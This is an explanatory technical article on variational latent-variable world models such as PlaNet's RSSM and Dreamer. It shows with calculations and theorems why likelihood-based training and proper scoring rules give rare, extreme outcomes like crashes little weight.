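# Average and tail accuracy in variational latent-variable world models

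## What a variational world model is and what it is trained to do

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what it has observed so far and the actions it might take. The agent can be a robot arm, a program that plays a video game or the software that steers a car. With a good world model, engineers can test a manoeuvre in simulation before the agent carries it out, or train the agent on thousands of simulated manoeuvres without a single real one. The idea is fairly old. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, trace it to a control system that Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They write the general form as a probability distribution,

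$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ an action, $r$ a reward (a number that scores how well the task is going), $s$ a state that summarises the past, $t$ the time step and $\theta$ the adjustable parameters of the model.

A world model is variational if researchers train it by maximising a lower bound on the probability it assigns to recorded data. The bound is an average over the recording, and most of any recording is uneventful, so a driving model can score very well on it while underestimating the probability of a collision by a factor of a hundred.

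### The recurrent state-space model

The standard example is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced for an agent called PlaNet. PlaNet learned six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Its only observations were camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. The later Dreamer agents also use an RSSM.

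An RSSM keeps its summary of the past in two pieces. One is a memory $h_t$, which a recurrent neural network updates by a fixed rule from the previous memory, latent and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The other is a latent variable $s_t$, a quantity that appears nowhere in the data and that the model infers and draws at random. Around these sit four more components:

- The prior, $p(s_t \mid h_t)$, is the model's distribution over the next latent before the next image arrives.
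- The encoder produces the posterior, $q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, the distribution over the same latent once the image is in.
- The decoder, $p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)$, turns memory and latent back into an image.
- The reward predictor, $p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t)$, does the same for the reward.

Suppose a van waits at a side road ahead of the agent's car. Before the next image, the prior might spread its probability over latents in which the van stays put and latents in which it pulls out. Once the image arrives, the posterior concentrates on one or the other.

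The model combines a memory with a random latent because each alone has a weakness. A model with purely random transitions has trouble carrying information over many steps, while one with purely deterministic transitions can represent only one future. Hafner and colleagues add that a planner can easily exploit the mistakes of a deterministic model. When they removed each part in turn, both mattered, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all. They were unsure why, but suggest that the tasks look random to an agent that cannot observe the full starting state, and that the noise may add a safety margin to the plans.

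### The bound and its two terms

Ideally, training would maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded images given the recorded actions, $\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})$. That requires an integral over every possible sequence of latents, which nobody can compute for a neural network. The way round is to multiply and divide by the encoder's distribution $q$ inside the integral, which turns the integral into an expectation under $q$. Jensen's inequality then applies: the logarithm of an expectation is at least as large as the expectation of the logarithm. Splitting the result into two groups of terms gives the evidence lower bound (ELBO) for a sequence:

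$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \ \ge\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)\big] \ -\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\big] \Big)$$

The formula leaves out the memory $h_t$ to save space, and the reward enters as another prediction alongside the image. The gap between the two sides depends on the encoder $q$ and is zero when $q$ equals the exact posterior under the model.

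The first term in the sum, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the observed image, given a latent sampled from the posterior. PlaNet's decoder is a Gaussian with its variance fixed at one, so this log-probability is a constant minus half the sum of squared errors over the image's 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values.

The right-hand term is the KL divergence from posterior to prior, which is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities under the posterior. It measures how much the new image changed the model's distribution over the latent. If the prior gives each of the van's two options a probability of one half and the image leaves no doubt about which is correct, the term is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the prior already matched the posterior, the term is zero. The term's gradient pulls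 the prior towards the posterior, which is how the model learns to predict, and also pulls the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from storing information that the prior cannot predict.

DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*), the version that most later work starts from, tunes these two pulls separately by computing the KL term twice. One copy trains the prior with the posterior frozen and has weight 1, while the other trains the posterior with the prior frozen and has weight 0.1. Each copy has a floor of 1 nat, so neither produces a gradient on a step where the prior and posterior agree to within a nat (PlaNet had a similar allowance of 3 nats). The two copies always have the same value, so together they count the KL term 1.1 times, and the floor can only increase the penalty. Up to constants, the negative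 of the loss is therefore still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, though a looser one than the ELBO. *From Observations to Events* (2026) derives the ELBO for an RSSM and gets the same form as DreamerV3's objective.

The bound also trains the random part of the transition only one step ahead. During training, the encoder infers the latent state from a real image at every time step, so errors in the prior are not carried into the next step. A model that predicted one step perfectly would also predict many steps perfectly, but the PlaNet paper points out that when a model has limited capacity, the best one-step predictor need not be the best multi-step predictor.

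### Searching for actions and training a policy

Once trained, the model can generate a rollout, a sequence of future steps in which each prediction feeds into the next. The model receives no images during a rollout, so only the prior moves the latent forward. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a driving simulator, information about an obstacle that was present in the posterior faded over 15 steps of rollout, though this result comes from a single trained model.

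PlaNet uses rollouts to search for a plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM). At each decision it draws 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions, rolls each one out once, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best 100. It then draws 1,000 new candidates from a distribution fitted to those 100. After ten rounds it takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes the next image and plans again. The whole search takes place in latent space, without decoding any images.

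Dreamer uses rollouts to train a policy, a network that maps states directly to actions. Researchers call this training in imagination. Starting from states in the recorded data, the DreamerV3 world model and the policy (the "actor") generate 16-step trajectories. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward after those 16 steps, and the actor learns to choose actions with higher estimated returns. The actor then acts in the real environment without search.

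Both procedures aim at expected reward. PlaNet sums the mean predicted rewards along a single sampled trajectory per candidate. DreamerV3's critic learns a whole distribution over returns, but the algorithm uses only its expectation, and it scales returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles so that outliers do not set the scale. Suppose a crash has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 per decision. If the model had that probability exactly right, one round of PlaNet's search, with its 12,000 simulated steps, would contain about one crash, which would count against whichever action sequence drew it. If the model put the probability at 1 in 1,000,000, about one round in eighty would contain a crash. A planner of this kind makes little use of the difference, so the model may not be the only cause when an agent handles rare events badly.

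### Average accuracy and tail accuracy

Average accuracy is prediction quality averaged over the data distribution. The ELBO on held-out recordings and mean squared error per pixel both measure it. Tail accuracy is how well the model predicts the probability of rare, extreme outcomes and how they unfold, and a model can get either of these right without the other. In the example, the crash happens about 100 times in a million decisions, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, which is too low by a factor of about 100. Another model could generate crashes at the right rate but show the car passing through the barrier and driving on.

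A common summary of the bad end of a distribution is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A CVaR figure means little without that fraction. Suppose the crash costs 1,000,000 and every other outcome costs nothing. The true expected cost per decision is 100, but the model's is 1. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, the true mean cost is 2,000 and the model's is 20. Over the worst 0.01%, they are 1,000,000 and 10,000. Over the worst millionth, both are 1,000,000, because every outcome in that fraction is a crash under either distribution, so CVaR no longer reveals the model's hundredfold error.

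A crash either happens or does not, but other outcomes, such as an impact force or a financial loss, have a size, so the shape of the tail matters. A heavy tail decays like a power of the value. If the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-2}$, doubling $x$ divides that probability by four, however large $x$ already is, so very large values keep an appreciable probability. A light tail, such as the Gaussian's, decays faster than any power. The probability that a Gaussian value is more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 740, and for six standard deviations it is about 1 in a billion. Someone who fits a Gaussian to a heavy-tailed quantity can get the middle of the distribution nearly right but misjudge the probability of the largest values by many orders of magnitude.

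### Three meanings of "average"

People who complain that a world model "averages" can have quite different things in mind.

"Average accuracy" may mean the average over training examples. PlaNet trains on batches of 50 sequences, each 50 steps long, drawn uniformly at random from recorded experience, and improves the mean score over them. An event that occupies one in 10,000 recorded steps appears in roughly one batch in four, as one of its 2,500 steps.

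They may mean the sum over output dimensions. For each image, the reconstruction term adds 12,288 squared errors with equal weight, whether the pixel shows the sky or a child at the kerb. A small object therefore contributes few terms to each sum, even if it appears in every image in the data.

They may instead mean that the prediction is a mean of several possible outcomes. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a model that must output a single point minimizes squared error by predicting the conditional mean. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the mean of the two routes runs through the obstacle. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) uses this case to argue that such a prediction may not correspond to any possible future, and that averaging can completely hide a rare failure branch.

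It is tempting to infer that a model trained on an average over examples must predict such mean outcomes. The inference fails for a model that samples a latent. Its distribution over the next image is a mixture,

$$p(o_t \mid h_t) = \int p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)\, p(s_t \mid h_t)\, ds_t,$$

and each draw of $s_t$ can decode to a different, sharp picture. One region of latents can stand for "the van pulls out" and another for "the van waits". A third region, with prior probability 1 in 10,000, can stand for the crash. Averaging the loss over examples does nothing to rule this out. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the best achievable average score belongs to the model that gives the crash exactly 1 in 10,000.

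Real models use this capacity to varying degrees. PlaNet's latents are Gaussian, so their distribution has a single peak. *MDN-VJEPA* points out that a single Gaussian spread over two distinct futures may put much of its probability on the region between them, although a non-linear decoder can compensate by mapping neighbouring latents to very different images. DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian latents with categorical ones, as *MuDreamer* (2024) recounts, and a categorical variable can put probability on separate options with none in between. Even so, *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, a short 2026 paper, found that making Dreamer keep distinct hypotheses about mutually exclusive futures raised its score by 4.5% and reduced the variance in its returns by 28% on a simulated game of tag. The evidence is limited to one small game, but the direction of the effect makes sense.

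### Which current models still optimise the bound

Much of the recent evidence about world models and rare events comes from systems that are not variational in the sense above, so it helps to group these systems by the objective used to train their predictor.

The Dreamer family up to DreamerV3 optimises the modified ELBO, which researchers still use widely. *NashDreamer* (2026) applies its prediction loss and two KL terms to games with hidden information. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with DreamerV3 and two relatives, TWISTER and R2I, all of which learn their latents by reconstruction. Kwon and colleagues also train their driving model on the ELBO, since the "variational free energy" they minimise is the negative ELBO. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares Dreamer with two offshoots, NE-Dreamer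 and R2-Dreamer, which drop image reconstruction and instead align latents with the encoder's own summary of the image. Without a decoder, their loss no longer bounds the likelihood of the observations.

Despite its name, Dreamer 4 also no longer has a variational world model, since its training includes no KL term between a posterior and a prior. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaces the RSSM with two transformers trained one after the other. The tokenizer compresses video frames and learns by filling in masked patches, with a loss that combines squared error and perceptual similarity. The dynamics model predicts the compressed frames and is trained with shortcut forcing, a form of flow matching. The policy still learns in imagination, but its update now uses only the sign of an action's advantage, that is, whether the return beat the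 value estimate. A catastrophic shortfall and a slight one therefore carry equal weight in the policy update, although the size of the shortfall still affects the policy through the value estimates.

Flow matching and diffusion are closely related ways to train a generator. Both train a network with squared error to recover clean data, or the direction towards it, from mixtures of that data and Gaussian noise in varying proportions. To generate, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. At the noisiest level, the network does little more than predict the mean of the dataset, as Hafner and colleagues remark about their own loss. But after a few steps the partly denoised input resembles one future more than the others, and the prediction narrows to that one. Different starting noise leads to different futures rather than to their average.

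Many large video world models combine such a generator with a variational autoencoder, a network trained with a single-input version of the ELBO and used only for compression. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) takes its video autoencoder from another model, Wan2.2, and keeps it frozen throughout training. *CosmosAlign* (2026), which adapts Cosmos 3 to traffic video, reports that the generator is trained by rectified flow, a kind of flow matching. Cosmos 3's predecessor, Cosmos-Predict2.5, described in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), also uses an autoencoder for compression and a separate generator for prediction. The pattern is common in driving. Zeng and Dong's *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) lists diffusion or flow matching as the dynamics model for more than half of the neural simulators it compares. In these systems, the KL term shaped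 how video was compressed but played no part in learning to predict what happens next.

The distance from the ELBO is smaller than it looks, however. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the commonly used diffusion losses have the form

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \tfrac{1}{2} \int w(\lambda)\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{\epsilon}(z_\lambda; \lambda) - \epsilon\big\|^2 \, d\lambda,$$

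where $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\epsilon$ the noise that went into the data, $z_\lambda$ the noisy data and $\hat{\epsilon}$ the network's estimate of that noise. With $w = 1$ at every noise level, this is the negative ELBO up to a constant. If $w$ never increases as the signal gets cleaner, the loss equals the negative ELBO for copies of the data with Gaussian noise added, again up to a constant. Standard flow matching meets that condition. Dreamer 4's objective is a looser relative, because it adds a term that trains the network to match two of its own smaller steps with one large one, and the theorem does not cover that. For latent diffusion the bound concerns the compressed frames, so whatever the autoencoder discarded lies outside it. Findings about diffusion models therefore carry over to variational ones where they concern the average over examples,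 and much less readily where they concern the pull between posterior and prior.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together, in a design known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The loss is the squared error between the predicted and actual embeddings of the next frame, plus a regulariser that keeps the embeddings spread out like a Gaussian. The regulariser stops the encoder from reducing the error by mapping every image to the same point. The loss has no variational term, and the model has no decoder or reward predictor. To plan, the system uses CEM to search for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the embedding of a goal image.

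The predictor here is deterministic, so it does predict the mean outcome. *VJEPA* (2026) shows that training with a deterministic JEPA loss amounts to maximum likelihood under a Gaussian with fixed variance, and proposes a variational version that predicts a distribution over embeddings. Without that change, if the crash has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the best prediction under squared error is the ordinary outcome's embedding moved one ten-thousandth of the way towards the crash's embedding.

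## Why an average over the data gives rare outcomes little weight

A model that samples its latents can predict the crash as a separate outcome instead of blurring it into the ordinary one. Training pulls the crash's predicted probability towards the true one, but the pull is extremely weak, as a short calculation shows.

### The penalty for misjudging one event

Let $P$ be the true distribution of the next observation, given the past and the chosen action, and let $Q$ be the model's distribution. The expected log-likelihood of $Q$ falls short of the best attainable value by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$. Now single out one event, the crash, to which the truth gives probability $p$ and the model gives probability $q$ (here a number, not the encoder's distribution). For any observation $o$ that shows a crash, the ratio inside the KL divergence splits into two factors:

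$$\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)} = \frac{p}{q} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid \text{crash})}{Q(o \mid \text{crash})}$$

Observations without a crash split in the same way, with $1-p$ and $1-q$. Taking logarithms and averaging under $P$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} + p\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{crash}} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{no crash}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{crash}}$ compares the two distributions over what a crash looks like, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{no crash}}$ does the same for everything else. Neither can be negative. The part that depends only on $p$ and $q$ is therefore the least the model can lose by misjudging the crash's probability, and it loses exactly that much when it has everything else right.

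For $p$ = 1/10,000 and $q$ = 1/1,000,000, the term $p \ln(p/q)$ is 0.00046 nats and the term in $1-p$ is −0.00010 nats, so the penalty is about 0.00036 nats per decision.

The formula also includes mistakes about how a crash unfolds, and it multiplies them by the same factor $p$. Suppose the model predicts that the car passes through the barrier, and so gives real crash images a log-probability 100 nats too low. The average over all decisions falls by 0.01 nats.

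PlaNet's reconstruction term weights the mean squared error per colour value by 6,144, half the number of values in an image. If colours run from 0 to 1, a model gains 0.00036 nats by cutting that mean squared error by about 0.00000006, which is equivalent to correcting an error of 0.027 in the red value of a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues round the images to 5 bits per colour before training, which leaves 32 levels about 0.03 apart. A hundredfold error about crashes therefore adds less to the loss than an error of one rounding step in one colour value of one pixel.

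The penalty for other errors follows from the same formula:

| Model's probability (truth: 1 in 10,000) | Error | Penalty in nats per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 times too high | 0.0095 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 times too high | 0.00067 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 times too low | 0.00014 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times too low | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 times too low | 0.0011 |

When the event's actual probability $p$ and the model's probability $q$ are both small, and $q$ is far too low, the penalty is roughly $p\,(\ln(p/q) - 1)$. It is proportional to how often the event happens but grows only with the logarithm of the error, so a model that puts the crash at one in a billion is penalized only three times as much as one that puts it at one in a million. The table also shows that the penalty for overstating the crash probability a hundredfold is 26 times as large as the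 penalty for understating it a hundredfold. This is because overstating it lowers the score on every ordinary decision, whereas understating it lowers the score only when a crash occurs. Someone who cares about safety would usually want understatement to be penalized more.

Attaching a huge negative reward to the crash helps less than one might expect, even though the model has to predict rewards too. During training, PlaNet predicts the reward from a latent that the encoder has inferred using the current image. A crash reward of −1,000,000 therefore strongly pushes the encoder to mark crashes clearly in the latent. But if the probability that the prior assigns to the marked region is wrong by a factor of 100, the error still adds only 0.00036 nats to the average loss, regardless of the size of the reward.

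### The objection from unlimited data

Log-likelihood does penalize a model for giving rare outcomes too little probability. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason for the wide use of cross-entropy, which is the same score with its sign reversed. The loss on an event that occurs is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave it, and this loss grows without limit as $q$ goes to zero. A model that gives crashes zero probability would therefore incur an infinite loss the first time one appeared in the data.

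All of this is correct. A learner with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation can remove every error, so it doesn't matter that one error carries a penalty of 0.00036 nats and another a penalty of 50 nats. The size of the penalty starts to matter when data or capacity is limited, or when optimisation is imperfect.

The infinite loss is also a limited safeguard, because it applies only when a model gives zero probability to something that happens. If a model gives a crash a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, its loss on that crash is 13.8 nats, against 9.2 nats for a model with the right probability of 1 in 10,000. PlaNet's decoder cannot give any image a density of zero. With colour values between 0 and 1, the worst possible image scores 6,144 nats below the best one. Averaged over 10,000 decisions, that gap is about 0.6 nats per decision, and the gap for a real crash image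 would be smaller because it differs from the expected image in far fewer than all of its pixels.

### Limited data

If a crash has probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent decisions, it occurs $np$ times on average, and the probability that it never occurs is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. For $p = 1/10{,}000$, that probability is about 90% with 1,000 decisions, 37% with 10,000, and 5% with 30,000.

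If a recording contains no crash, a model that underestimates the probability of a crash scores higher than the correct model. Over 10,000 decisions without a crash, the model with $q$ = 1/1,000,000 has a log-likelihood about 1 nat higher than the model with the true probability, and a model with $q = 0$ scores slightly higher still. Strict properness doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the expected score, while the learner is trained only on the average over its own recording.

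Even when crashes do appear in the data, their frequency gives only a rough estimate of their true probability. A recording of 100,000 decisions contains 10 crashes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the average takes a million decisions. With few examples, a flexible network can also tie the one crash it has seen to incidental details, such as the colour of the van, and predict a crash with near certainty in that scene and nowhere else.

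*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can, in general, accurately estimate the missing mass in relative terms. The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample, and an estimate is accurate in relative terms if its ratio to the true value approaches 1 as the sample grows. This is the right standard for rare events because an estimate of zero for a probability of 1 in 10,000 is off by only 0.0001 in absolute terms, yet it leaves out the entire risk.

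Mossel and Ohannessian's proof constructs two distributions that a sample may fail to tell apart. It starts with a distribution in which outcome $x$ has probability $2^{-x}$. It then splits each outcome after the first into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the probability and the other three quarters, without revealing which is which. If a sample contains every outcome up to and including the first member of some pair, and nothing beyond, the total probability of the unseen outcomes is 7/5 as large under one split of that pair as under the other. The sample is identical in both cases, so any estimator returns the same answer and must be wrong for at least one. They showed that the probability of drawing such a sample does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. They also proved a parallel result for continuous quantities, where the target is the probability that the next value exceeds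 every value seen so far.

The theorem shows that data alone cannot determine the probability of unseen events, but it does not predict large errors. The proof guarantees only that the estimator will be off by at least one part in 10,000 with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to improve these constants. Estimation becomes possible under assumptions about the shape of the distribution. For power-law tails, the Good–Turing estimator, a method from the 1950s, succeeds by taking the fraction of observations whose value appears exactly once in the sample. A world model will still assign some probability to unseen events, but that number comes from the architecture and the training procedure, and the average score does not show whether it is accurate.

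### Limited capacity and imperfect optimisation

If the model family does not contain the true distribution, maximum likelihood selects the member with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Reducing one error can then increase another, and maximum likelihood trades them off according to how much each adds to the divergence. The table shows how much errors about the crash add.

Suppose that 1% of decisions are made on ice, where the crash probability is 1 in 100, and the rest on dry road, where it is 1 in 1,000,000. The overall crash rate is then about 1 in 10,000. A model that does not track ice and predicts 1 in 10,000 everywhere gets the overall rate right, but its probability on ice is a hundred times too low. Ignoring ice raises the average loss by only about 0.00046 nats per decision. If representing ice takes up latent capacity that could otherwise reduce the mean squared error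 per colour value by one part in ten million, then the model of limited size with the lowest average loss ignores ice. Only a reweighted loss or a larger model would change this.

A variational model also maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, the ELBO, instead of the likelihood. The ELBO is strictly proper only to the extent that the encoder can match the exact posterior. Where it can't, training may produce a model whose posterior is easy to approximate instead of one that is closer to the truth. Any gap between the bound and the likelihood on crash images again has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the average.

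Even with enough capacity and data, a model trained by gradient descent can be slow to learn the probability of a rare event. Suppose a crash has a true probability $p$ of 1/10,000, the model gives it a probability $q$ of 1/1,000,000, and training adjusts only the log-odds, $z = \ln(q/(1-q))$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $z$ is $q - p$, which starts at about −0.0001. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, $q$ takes about 46,000 steps to reach half its true value. Now suppose a van pulls out half the time and the model gives that a probability of 0.005, which is also 100 times too low. Reaching half the true value then takes about 10 steps.

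These step counts do not carry over directly to real training. Hafner and colleagues train PlaNet with the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter used only to predict the crash would learn much faster than calculated. But if the network uses the same weights for crashes and ordinary scenes, the recent gradients come almost entirely from ordinary scenes. They also clip the gradient at a norm of 1,000, which limits the influence of any single exceptional batch.

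### Why a different proper score does not help

So far the argument has concerned the log-likelihood and one event with a fixed probability. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that no proper scoring rule, logarithmic or otherwise, can ensure that a forecaster reports the tail's limiting behaviour honestly. Their Theorem 5.4 extends a result that Taillardat and colleagues had proved for one popular score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome.

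$\bar S(F, G)$ is the expected score of forecast $F$ when the outcomes come from $G$, and lower scores are better. The scoring rule is proper if $\bar S(G,G) \le \bar S(F,G)$ for all $F$ and $G$. One distribution has a heavier tail than another if it can produce larger values, or if the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding $x$ goes to infinity as $x$ approaches their shared upper limit. Two distributions are tail equivalent if that ratio converges to a finite positive number. The theorem assumes that the class of permitted forecasts contains all mixtures of its members and at least one distribution with a heavier tail than the true distribution $G$. Then, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the class also contains a forecast that is not tail equivalent to $G$ and whose expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

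The proof is short. Mix a little of $F$ into the truth, $F_\lambda = \lambda F + (1-\lambda) G$, with a small weight $\lambda$. An expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under its parts, so

$$\bar S(F_\lambda, F_\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar S(F_\lambda, G) + \lambda\,\bar S(F_\lambda, F).$$

Properness implies that $\bar S(F_\lambda, F_\lambda) \le \bar S(G, F_\lambda)$ and that $\bar S(F_\lambda, F) \ge \bar S(F,F)$. Substituting both, splitting $\bar S(G, F_\lambda)$ into its two parts and rearranging gives

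$$0 \;\le\; \bar S(F_\lambda, G) - \bar S(G, G) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big(\bar S(G,F) - \bar S(F,F)\big).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero with $\lambda$, but the tail does not improve in step with it. The probability of exceeding $x$ under $F_\lambda$, divided by the same probability under $G$, equals $(1-\lambda)$ plus $\lambda$ times the corresponding ratio for $F$. For any $\lambda > 0$, however small, this sum goes to infinity as $x$ increases.

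The argument requires finite expected scores, which Brehmer and Strokorb treat as a minor restriction. This condition is often unnecessary for the log score, because the density of $F_\lambda$ is at least $(1-\lambda)$ times that of $G$, so forecasting $F_\lambda$ instead of $G$ loses at most $-\ln(1-\lambda)$. Suppose an impact force follows a standard Gaussian, and the forecast mixes in one part per million of a distribution whose probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-2}$. The forecast loses at most about a millionth of a nat, but its exceedance probability is too high by a factor of about 30 at six standard deviations and about $10^{15}$ at ten.

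A max-functional is a property of a distribution whose value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values. Examples are the largest possible outcome and the extreme value index of a heavy-tailed distribution, which describes how slowly its tail decays. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that a forecast can have the wrong value of any max-functional, by as large a margin as the permitted distributions allow, and still come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. The theorem also covers scores weighted towards extreme outcomes, as long as the weighted score is proper.

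Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, asked whether a collection of proper scores could detect every wrong tail, since a forecast that looks good under one score may look bad under another. They proved that such a collection would be of little use. Suppose that for every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth $G$, some score in the collection separates the forecast from $G$ by at least a fixed margin. If the truth is instead any of those heavier-tailed distributions and $G$ is the forecast, the penalties that the collection assigns to $G$ have no upper limit. For a class of scores that includes the CRPS, swapping forecast and truth leaves the penalty unchanged, so tails that are too heavy also receive unlimited penalties. The collection can therefore be used to detect a wrong tail but not to rank two wrong tails, and ranking imperfect forecasts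 is the main reason to use proper scores. In response, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, proposed scoring only the largest observations, each divided by a high threshold, instead of the full forecast.

### Tails that are too light

The forecast in Brehmer and Strokorb's proof has too heavy a tail, which makes it overly cautious. For a planner in a car, a tail that is too light is more dangerous. Their construction cannot produce one, because mixing a lighter-tailed distribution into the truth only scales the true tail down slightly. For the log score, replacing the true tail above a high threshold with a lighter one works instead.

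Let the true probability of exceeding $y$ be $y^{-\alpha}$ for $y \ge 1$, a Pareto distribution. Its variance is finite if $\alpha > 2$ and infinite otherwise. The forecast copies the true density up to a threshold $u$. Beyond $u$ it keeps the correct total probability, $u^{-\alpha}$, but arranges it as the right half of a Gaussian that starts at $u$ and has scale $\sigma$. The two densities differ only beyond $u$, so the expected loss is

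$$\mathrm{KL} = u^{-\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{g_u(Y)}{h_u(Y)} \,\Big|\, Y > u\right],$$

where $g_u$ is the Pareto density given that $Y$ exceeds $u$, and $h_u$ is the half-Gaussian density. The logarithm of $h_u$ contains the term $-(Y-u)^2 / (2\sigma^2)$, so the loss depends on the mean squared excess over the threshold. For $\alpha > 2$ this mean is $2u^2/((\alpha-1)(\alpha-2))$, and working out the remaining terms gives

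$$\mathrm{KL} = u^{-\alpha}\left[\frac{u^2}{\sigma^2(\alpha-1)(\alpha-2)} + \ln\frac{\sigma}{u} + \ln\alpha - 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\pi}{2}\right].$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, the largest term shrinks to zero like $u^{2-\alpha}$ as the threshold $u$ rises. If $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $u$, the whole loss shrinks faster, like $u^{-\alpha}$. A forecast with a Gaussian tail can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best expected log score, even though the true tail is a power law.

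If $\alpha = 3$ and the true probability of exceeding the threshold $u$ is 1 in 10,000, then $u$ is about 21.5. With $\sigma = u$, the bracket equals 0.49 and the forecast loses 0.00005 nats, about a seventh of the penalty for the misjudged crash. At five times the threshold, the forecast's exceedance probability is about 126 times too low. At ten times the threshold, the true probability is 1 in 10 million but the forecast's is about 2 in $10^{23}$, so a designer who relied on the forecast would treat such values as impossible.

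For $\alpha \le 2$, by contrast, the mean squared excess is infinite, so the log score gives the light tail an infinite expected loss for every threshold and every $\sigma$.

The infinite loss is only limited reassurance, because it is an expectation and comes from values that a finite recording may not contain. If the forecast departs from the truth only where the exceedance probability is below 1 in 10,000, then 37% of recordings with 10,000 values contain nothing beyond the threshold, and on those recordings the forecast scores as well as the truth. The infinite loss also depends on the Gaussian's very fast decay. An exponential replacement tail is still lighter than any power law, but its loss is finite whenever the true mean is finite ($\alpha > 1$), and it again approaches zero as the threshold rises.

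### High quantiles and expected shortfall

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that limiting tail properties are often not the final concern in applications. People estimate an extreme value index mainly to extrapolate to a more tangible quantity, such as a high quantile (for example, the force that only one impact in 10,000 exceeds) or the expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk.

A property of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring function for point forecasts gives the property's true value, and no other, the best expected score. Squared error does this for the mean. Quantiles are elicitable. Expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own, but it is when paired with the matching quantile, so a score can assess the two together. No max-functional is elicitable unless it is constant. Suppose two distributions have different values of the property, and we mix them in varying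 proportions. The expected scores of the two values change gradually with the proportions, so at some mixture they tie. But a max-functional equals the larger of the two values at every mixture, and a valid scoring function would have to give that value a strictly better expected score than the other. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, pairing a max-functional with any finite number of well-behaved quantities does not make it jointly elicitable, as pairing with the quantile does for expected shortfall.

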